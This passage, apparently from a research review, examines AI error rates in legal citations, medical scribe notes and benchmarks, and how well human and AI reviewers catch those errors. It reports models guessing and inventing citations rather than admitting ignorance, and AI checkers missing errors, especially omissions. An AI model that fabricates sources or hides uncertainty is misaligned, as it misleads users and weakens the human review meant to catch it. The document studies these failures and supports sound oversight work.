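which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6, so the model should admit that it doesn't know. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and is worth giving. (For a threshold of 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

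This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained under the new scoring guessed less. But an experiment on US case law found the behaviour they describe. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case and hid the words saying what that case decided. Models had to choose the missing description from a list or answer that none of the options fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right description wasn't on the list. Six generative models still chose a wrong description in many of those items, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. All six were cheaper models run with low reasoning settings or none, so stronger models may guess less often.

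Panasonic Connect's suggestion to tell a model to admit ignorance helps only a little. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

### Invented citations in legal work

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the Stanford study that the ABA committee cited. The researchers tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval-augmented generation, after LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they began, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

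The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, so an answer could fail even if every case in it existed. Later writers sometimes miss this. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) wrongly describes the 17% to 33% as a rate of fabricated citations.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, June 2026) measured fabrication on its own. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

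The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the best version of GPT-4o invented only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented 6.57%. The difference between those two models is too large to be due to chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose more obscure ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with a median of 105 for one GPT-4o model. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors on obscure cases, because fewer documents discuss them.

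A document with more citations is also more likely to contain a fake one. If each citation's chance of being fake is independent of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. With 40 citations, the chance at the GPT-4o rate rises to 39%.

These rates are probably not typical of all legal drafting. Liu and colleagues reconstructed their prompts from real filings in which courts had found invented citations, so models may be especially likely to fail on these tasks. They also didn't count real cases that the models misdescribed, so the total number of faulty citations is higher than their figures.

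The best current models do far better in a test on Thai law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on citing statutes from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the sections it cited. A version of GLM with extra legal training still invented 11.1%, so a tool's design for legal work is weak evidence that its citations exist, though the ABA committee accepts such design as a reason for less review.

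When the models in *NitiBench+* had a search tool, how often they invented citations depended on whether they used it. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none. Qwen3-8B, a small model, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal seldom or never searched, and they invented 19.2% and 19.4% of their citations, respectively. An employee may not be able to tell from an answer whether the model searched before writing it.

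The Thai results don't show that the newest models have stopped inventing American cases. Statutes have numbered sections, so a guessed number will often belong to a real one, but a guessed combination of case name, court and year rarely matches a real case.

The database used for checking can also change the measured rate. Ovcharov took 400 answers about Ukrainian law from four smaller or older models and looked up their citations in a database of provisions cited by Ukrainian courts. With an early version of the database, which contained few court decisions, the models appeared to have invented 15% to 21% of their citations. Ten weeks later, with a much larger version, the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. All 54 distinct citations flagged with the early version were to real provisions. The models' ranking changed too, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from first to third.

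Liu and colleagues collected court briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and found that CourtListener, a free database, lacked about 10% of the citations in them. A lawyer who checked citations only against CourtListener could mistake many real cases for fakes.

| Study | Models or tools | Counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and Surani | LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools, 2024 | Incorrect or misgrounded answer | 17% to 33% of queries |
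| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Non-existent or misnamed US case | About 25% of citations |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, mid-2024 | Non-existent or misnamed US case | 1.23% of citations |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Non-existent or misnamed US case | 6.57% of citations |
| *NitiBench+* | Claude Fable 5.2, without search | Non-existent Thai law or section | 0.02% of citations |
| *NitiBench+* | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, without search | Non-existent Thai law or section | 0.2% of citations |
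| *NitiBench+* | GLM 5.3 Flash, without search | Non-existent Thai law or section | 14.9% of citations |
| Ovcharov | Claude Haiku 4.5 and three others | Ukrainian provision missing from the larger database | 0.1% to 1.1% of citations |

### Real sources that don't support the claim

As fabrication becomes rarer in the best models, misgrounding makes up more of the remaining risk. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop treating invented cases as the main test of a legal tool. They would instead test whether the law permits the claim, which requires the source to exist, support the statement, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, and have the legal force the tool attributes to it.

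The main example is a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The person might rush an appeal, or give up on day 31 when they still have about a month to file.

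This error would pass an existence check. It could also pass a hasty support check, because a lawyer who opened the cited paragraph would find the 30 days there. Only someone who read the next paragraph with the client's facts in mind would notice the error. Even under the Tenth Circuit's new certificate, the person reviewing a filing would have to check whether another rule applies instead.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail, including citing a non-existent source, presenting a dissent as binding law, relying on a rule that has since changed, and accepting a false assumption in the question. They also object to an answer that makes no false claims but merely tells the person to see a lawyer, leaving out a deadline that the tool could have given correctly.

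The pilot's 18 answers were written by hand to test whether the labels worked, so they don't show how often models make these errors. The near-zero rates in *NitiBench+* don't show this either, because they only measure whether a section exists.

Court records show that misgrounding, which means citing a real authority for a point it doesn't support, is common among the errors people discover. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, of which 933 (42%) included misgrounding. The true share may be higher, since an opposing lawyer can expose an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the point.

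### Errors in AI scribes' notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from 142 consultations. These included British consultations with real doctors and actors as patients, American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. For the largest part of the audit, three commercial AI scribes wrote up the same consultations in August 2026.

An AI model made 12 separate passes through every note and flagged 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance left 5,898. Two AI models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of which repeated the same error. The findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

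Of these findings, 33.5% were facts the scribe recorded wrongly, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions. Most of the rest were details placed in the wrong part of the note. The largest group of related errors concerned allergies and medication, like the missing blood thinner in the earlier example. One note listed a painkiller at half its actual dose. Another listed an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording, and that entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

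The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The consultations also weren't routine clinic visits, so a particular hospital's rate could be higher or lower.

A bigger difficulty is that the result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of 115 notes again under different standards. Their original method found faults in 27.8%. One of the two reviewing models, working alone under the same strict instruction, found faults in 54.8%. The other model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, found faults in 96.5%.

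Two doctors checked samples of the findings and mostly agreed with them. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a different sample. But the two also accepted all 13 of the findings mixed in with those samples that the AI reviewers had rejected. Either the AI reviewers were too strict, or doctors tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

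Measured omission rates are especially sensitive to the audit method. In earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The share in their own audit is much lower, partly because their reviewers counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. The results are closer when measured as the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and doctors who assessed their own AI-drafted notes in an earlier study found them in 18%.

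NHS England tells hospitals to ask suppliers for an omission rate, but the rate is of little use unless the supplier also explains what it counted as an omission and who did the counting. A hospital comparing two products would need to apply the same standard to both.

Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes for comparison, so they can't say whether AI scribes make records worse. They cite a scribe company's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same visits. The company had an interest in the result, and the study relied on a single yes-or-no rating. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that the notes a scribe replaces were free of errors.

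### Repeated questions and past experience

Users can't tell from an average error rate whether a tool that handled one task will handle the next one like it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. They asked 18 models every question six times.

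The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the repeated runs to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Repeating an identical question explains little of the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right four times in a row on 97.5% of questions. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been about 91% (0.978⁴). When this model gets a question wrong, it usually gets it wrong every time, so a user who asks again will probably get the same wrong answer and may take the agreement as confirmation.

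Most of the drop came from the variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had all their errors on just one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which people had checked was unambiguous and had the same logic as the rest.

In Kelly and colleagues' results, models that succeeded on three similar questions often failed repeatedly on the fourth. A tool that has summarised three leases correctly may therefore fail on a fourth with slightly different wording, even if the lawyer using it expects it to succeed. This weakens the case for reducing review after good experience with a tool, as ABA Opinion 512 allows.

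Personal experience is also usually too limited to reveal a low error rate. A tool that gets 97.8% of varied questions right has about a one in three chance of answering 50 in a row without a mistake. Many of its users would remember a perfect record, although about one answer in 45 is wrong.

A product that users have come to trust can also get worse when its model changes. In Liu and colleagues' test, the model behind free ChatGPT in late 2025 invented case citations about five times as often as the one behind it in mid-2024.

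Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed for *Humanity's First Exam*, so its scores aren't error rates for office work. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and on groups of text-only questions the nine best models scored 83% to 97% under the strict measure. The exam doesn't measure how often small changes in a contract or spreadsheet cause a model to fail.

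A large, specific record of past results can still justify less checking. One error in nearly 5,000 checked citations is a good reason to check less often whether the statutes exist when the same version of Claude cites Thai law, but not a reason to skip reading them. A lawyer's memory of 50 good answers isn't a substitute for such a record.

### Human errors on the same tasks

Policies compare AI output with correct work, but the practical alternative is work by people, who also make mistakes. In the briefs from before ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found 17 slips that the lawyers had missed. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, a well-known Supreme Court case, and another gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276. Liu and colleagues don't report a human error rate because they examined only passages that their software had flagged. These slips are easier to repair than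 citations to invented cases, because a reader can still find *Plyler* despite the missing letter.

Kelly and colleagues report that people working without calculators or the internet correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test. This score is inflated because the researchers had already removed every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Before that step, the human score was 80.3%. On a single try, the best models were more accurate than a typical person, even on questions chosen because models had got them wrong.

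However, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models did worst on tasks people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in images. A person is therefore well placed to check a model's count of the cracks in a photograph of a wall, but less well placed to check a long chain of reasoning.

The most impressive results come from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to write and run programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web it solved 46. The other four systems scored between 21 and 46 with web access, so GPT-6 Astra's score does not represent AI tools in general. Each system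 took the test only once, and the researchers graded only final answers, which a model can sometimes reach by faulty steps.

Chandra and colleagues at first thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the model's answer was right in each case.

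Verification rules usually treat the tool as wrong when it disagrees with the check. That is safe when the check is a database of court decisions, but not when it is a calculation by a tired engineer. If an engineer's hand calculation gives 45 and a strong model gives 54, the engineer should check both for mistakes before rejecting the model's figure.

Some of the weaker systems' mistakes resembled the answer about the 30-day deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right paper for a four-dimensional problem but used its formulas for five dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a relevant paper even though the question gave different ones. In each case the source was real and relevant, so a reviewer would have had to compare it with the question to see the error.

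## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

When a model applies a real formula to the wrong problem, a reviewer can catch the mistake only by checking whether the formula fits the problem. Most workplace policies rely on reviewers to do this successfully. Most experiments on whether they do come from medicine, where doctors worked with computer advice long before chatbots existed.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

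Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by copying a false sales figure from an AI summary. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no prompt, for example by overlooking a lawsuit the summary didn't mention.

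*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on medical liability, lists heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, add that people defer more to a tool when its output is harder to check. Many employees use AI because they are busy or the task is hard, so they often review its output under these conditions.

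In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate industrial plants because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask those operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people's attention drops within about half an hour when they watch a process in which almost nothing goes wrong. They also lose the skills needed to take over, because they no longer practise them.

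One study in Sánchez's review fits the point about skills. It covered 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

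The prevalence effect is another reason to expect reviewers to miss AI errors. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people stop searching each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

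If the same happens with AI output, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a tool makes errors in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, which leaves errors in 2% of outputs. A better model makes errors in only 1%, but its reviewers have grown used to good work and catch half, which leaves 0.5%. The error rate after review falls by a factor of four, while the model's own error rate falls by a factor of ten. An employer who assumed reviewers would still catch 80% of errors would expect 0.2%.

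The main experiments on reviewing AI output didn't compare rare errors with frequent ones, so they can't show whether the prevalence effect carries over to AI-written text. Reading a contract also differs from glancing at an X-ray because the reader isn't looking for one known target. Some informal support for the effect comes from Fox and colleagues, who report that participants at a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator described clinicians checking a product less as it proves reliable.

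### How wrong advice affects experts

The clearest measurement of automation bias in Sánchez's review comes from a 2023 experiment with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

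| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably don't match the harm in a real clinic, because nothing depended on the ratings and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from software that hospitals use.

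Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A firm that replaces a junior's draft with an AI draft may therefore face a weakness its reviewers already had, although the AI can produce many more drafts to review.

In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from England's health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have found unmarked scans reassuring. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, and a scan isn't a clinical note. Still, the result suggests that a doctor might be less likely to think of a blood thinner if a tidy note doesn't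 mention it.

Many policies rely on training to keep reviewers from missing AI errors. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they liked. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course didn't fully protect them from the errors. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course.

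Asking the tool to explain its answer does not reliably help reviewers catch errors either. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

People may resist wrong advice better if they have already reached their own conclusion. The paper *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Wrong advice had a much larger effect in the mammogram experiment, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

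### Experts who caught 44% of planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) describe an AI system they built to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without AI. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

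Dong and colleagues changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong and to verify its scores, but not that errors had been planted. After removing unsuitable cases, the researchers analysed 26 planted errors. They counted an error as caught if a participant disagreed with the planted score by choosing 1 or 2 on the five-point agreement scale.

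The participants caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Participants seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the participants had already scored the videos themselves, so anyone who kept an accurate score after seeing a false one from the AI did the right thing.

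Participants failed to flag most of the planted errors but, more importantly, the false scores rarely misled them. They gave 312 ratings on the planted errors and revised about 66. In 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, they moved towards the false score, which is under 4% of the 312.

Having reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's may protect the final result even when they are poor at spotting errors. But this requires them to do the whole task themselves, so a lawyer who asks an AI for a draft to avoid writing one would not save that time.

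The same study also has evidence for AI assistance. On scores that Dong and colleagues hadn't altered, the participants' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. This comparison favours the AI, because the researcher who decided which scores were correct had also read those comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the participants' original scores as the reference, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

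In one video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 participants accepted the error on first viewing, although the AI system caught it. One participant commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. A policy that makes users responsible for accuracy can't fix that kind of knowledge gap.

### Where doctors did better with AI

In the most encouraging trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient. One of them, chosen at random, could read an assessment by AMIE, an experimental Google AI system, and ask AMIE questions. A specialist in inherited heart disease then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist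 had used AI.

The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. They found important content missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it. A tool can reduce a doctor's omissions by raising points the doctor hadn't considered, even if it also omits things itself.

The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, or about seven cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists mostly identify hallucinations, but the trial doesn't establish this, because the 6.5% counts only those they noticed. If they had missed another seven, their catch rate would have been 50%. The specialists' verdict is better evidence, since it shows that any false statements the cardiologists missed didn't cancel out the benefit of using AMIE.

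The cardiologists also had good material to check against, including the original scans. In one case, AMIE flagged two measurements of how well a patient's heart pumped as inconsistent, which would mean one was wrong. A cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

In another case, AMIE reported a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. A model may also withdraw a correct statement under questioning, so asking the tool about a claim doesn't verify it.

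The trial has other limits. Several of its authors work for Google, the patients all came from one centre, and no doctor acted on the assessments. The cardiologists also knew when they were using AI, which could have affected how carefully they worked.

Sánchez describes a much larger trial in a Swedish breast-screening programme, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, which suggests that radiologists using AI did not miss more cases.

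The trial's result seems to conflict with those of the two small breast-screening experiments because they measured different things. The experiments measured what happens when AI is wrong, while the trial measured the overall effect of a system that was usually right. An employer needs both results, because a tool can improve average results while making its own errors harder to catch.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. In a trial of 50 doctors working through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better by copying its answers, but they had no easy way of knowing that. Sánchez's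 explanation fits these results, although none of the trials tested it.

Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone, especially on decision-making tasks.

This result is compatible with the cardiology and screening trials, which compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. Vaccaro and colleagues instead compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI is better alone, a person can lower the result by rejecting its correct answers. The finding undermines the assumption that human review always improves an AI tool's work, since that depends partly on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the tool. It doesn't mean that AI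 makes people worse at their jobs.

### Checking by software

If people miss too many errors, an employer can use software to check the output first, as Shoeibi and colleagues propose for EY. This avoids fatigue, but the software can miss errors too.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested one language model reviewing another's work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Claude then reviewed the pieces in a new session, without the conversation in which it had written them, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them separately.

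Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, or 56.7% of the total, while two separate reviews by Claude found only 42.7% between them. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 64% together, so some errors were probably hard for both.

The experiment doesn't quite show that a second opinion should come from a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may be the stronger reviewer. The 56.7% was also the best result for a mixed pair, and in other runs the figure was as low as 44.7%.

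The reviewers were much better at finding false statements than missing material. When it reviewed with the original request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the places where a required function was missing. About seven in ten of the problems it reported didn't match any planted error, although some may have been real faults. Song used a program to match reports to errors and didn't check its decisions by hand, so these figures are approximate.

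Software catches more errors when it can consult an outside source. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT models invent case citations, also tested programs that detect faulty citations. They put errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court decisions. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it had access to legal databases and the web, and 58.2% when it didn't.

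GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer would have to check about five flags to find two real problems. With the Opus 4.8 model, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was right in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. A firm has to decide whether to spend more time on false alarms or miss more errors.

GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. It also caught 83.2% of misdescribed decisions, a promising result for support checks, but 258 of the 300 AI-written descriptions were wrong, so a program that tended to reject descriptions would score well on them. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, while one brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 reached its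 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, so a full brief would need far more computing time.

Omissions are as hard for AI judges to catch as they are for people. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the transcript of a consultation and two versions of the note, one complete and one with an error. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, where chance would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

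Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The second version found 58.9% of the most serious omissions, so it would still miss about four in ten as serious as the blood thinner. Doctors could check their own notes against such a list, but these studies didn't test whether that helps.

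Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have a financial interest in the subject, but their results do not make automatic checking look good.

| Reviewer | Errors | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people with teaching experience (Dong and colleagues) | Altered AI scores | 44% | 10% of correct scores |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | Planted errors in code and text | 56.7% | Not reported for the pair |
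| GPT-5 with search (Liu and colleagues) | Faulty legal citations | 84.4% | 59.2% of flags |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (Liu and colleagues) | Faulty legal citations | 62.8% | 23.9% of flags |
| AI that lists facts, then checks them (Fox and colleagues) | Facts missing from clinical notes | 24.6% or 36.9% of notes, depending on the version | 2.7% or 6.2% of complete notes |

Fox and colleagues also describe an August 2026 preprint that directly compares human and automatic review of an AI scribe's notes. Bergman and colleagues, who wrote the preprint, all work for the company that makes the scribe. They compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations. Clinicians who reviewed the AI notes without help found errors in 6.2% of them, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

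The clinicians identified about a quarter of the faulty notes, assuming that every error the automated reviewer flagged was real and that the clinicians found nothing it missed. But the automated reviewer may have counted trivial faults that the clinicians saw and chose to ignore. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes judged faulty ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the reviewer and the standard. The company deserves some credit for publishing both figures, since it would benefit from the lower one.

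### How a test differs from a day's work

Errors are much more common in these experiments than in most real work. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, and Liu and colleagues put errors into half of their excerpts from briefs. If the prevalence effect applies, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors at work because errors are rarer there. People who see many errors in a test also have more reason to stop trusting the tool, so they may follow its bad advice less often than they would at work.

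When errors are rarer, reviewers also raise more false alarms for each error they catch. Suppose the reviewers in the study by Dong and colleagues checked 1,000 outputs, of which 10 were wrong. At a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%, they would find four or five of the errors but also reject 99 correct outputs, or more than 20 for every error they found. Reviewers who had to investigate that many false alarms would probably become less willing to object, and would then catch fewer errors.

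Participants also know that someone is studying them. Dong and colleagues warned theirs to verify the AI's scores, and few employees get such a reminder with every document. A tired doctor is likely to check less carefully than a volunteer in a study, but a doctor who knows the patient and may be liable for a mistake has reasons to check more carefully. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

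The choice of errors also matters. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that a participant couldn't have verified from the video alone, but some real errors can be verified only against a document that the reviewer has never seen.

Evidence from medical practice avoids some of these problems. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians caught a larger share of errors than reviewers did in most of the experiments, but they were checking one diagnosis against a tracing they could read.

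Fox and colleagues propose a similar test for AI scribes, in which clinicians would review the notes from the researchers' audit at a realistic speed. Commercial products made the errors in those notes, so nobody would need to plant any.

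## Calculations of when checking is feasible

ABA Opinion 512 lets lawyers rely on an AI tool's summaries of many contracts after testing it on a smaller subset, but gives no sample size. A test that finds no errors is stronger evidence when the sample is larger and the reviewer misses fewer errors. Whether checking every summary is practical depends on how long each check takes and how much time the tool saves.

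### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 contracts, picks 60 at random, compares each with the tool's summary and finds no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of 60 correct summaries in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. A tool with a 1% error rate would pass this test 55% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate would pass 16% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. For n clean summaries,

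upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the lawyer checks 60 summaries and finds no mistakes, the bound is about 4.9%, so up to about 49 of the 1,000 could be wrong. The true number may be much lower, but this test can't establish that. If the lawyer finds one mistake among the 60, the bound rises to about 7.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 summaries with no mistakes.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same point about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Even when a test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is above zero.

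The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every mistake. If the reviewer catches only 44% of them, as participants did in the experiment with teaching videos, a faulty summary may well pass as correct, and the bound must be divided by 0.44.

| Summaries reviewed, none found wrong | Upper bound if the reviewer catches every error | Upper bound at a 44% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 11% |
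| 299 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 680 | 0.44% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

At half an hour per contract, reviewing 60 takes 30 hours, reviewing 299 takes about 150, and reviewing all 1,000 takes 500. The test saves a lot of time on a large set but much less on a small one. With 300 contracts, a lawyer who wanted to rule out more than three bad summaries would have to review over half of them.

These bounds hold only if the sample is random, the contracts in it are independent of each other, and the tool and the kind of document stay the same. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier may not be independent. If the 60 contracts came from six landlords, and the tool got each landlord's standard form either always right or always wrong, the test would amount to six observations and the upper bound would be 39%.

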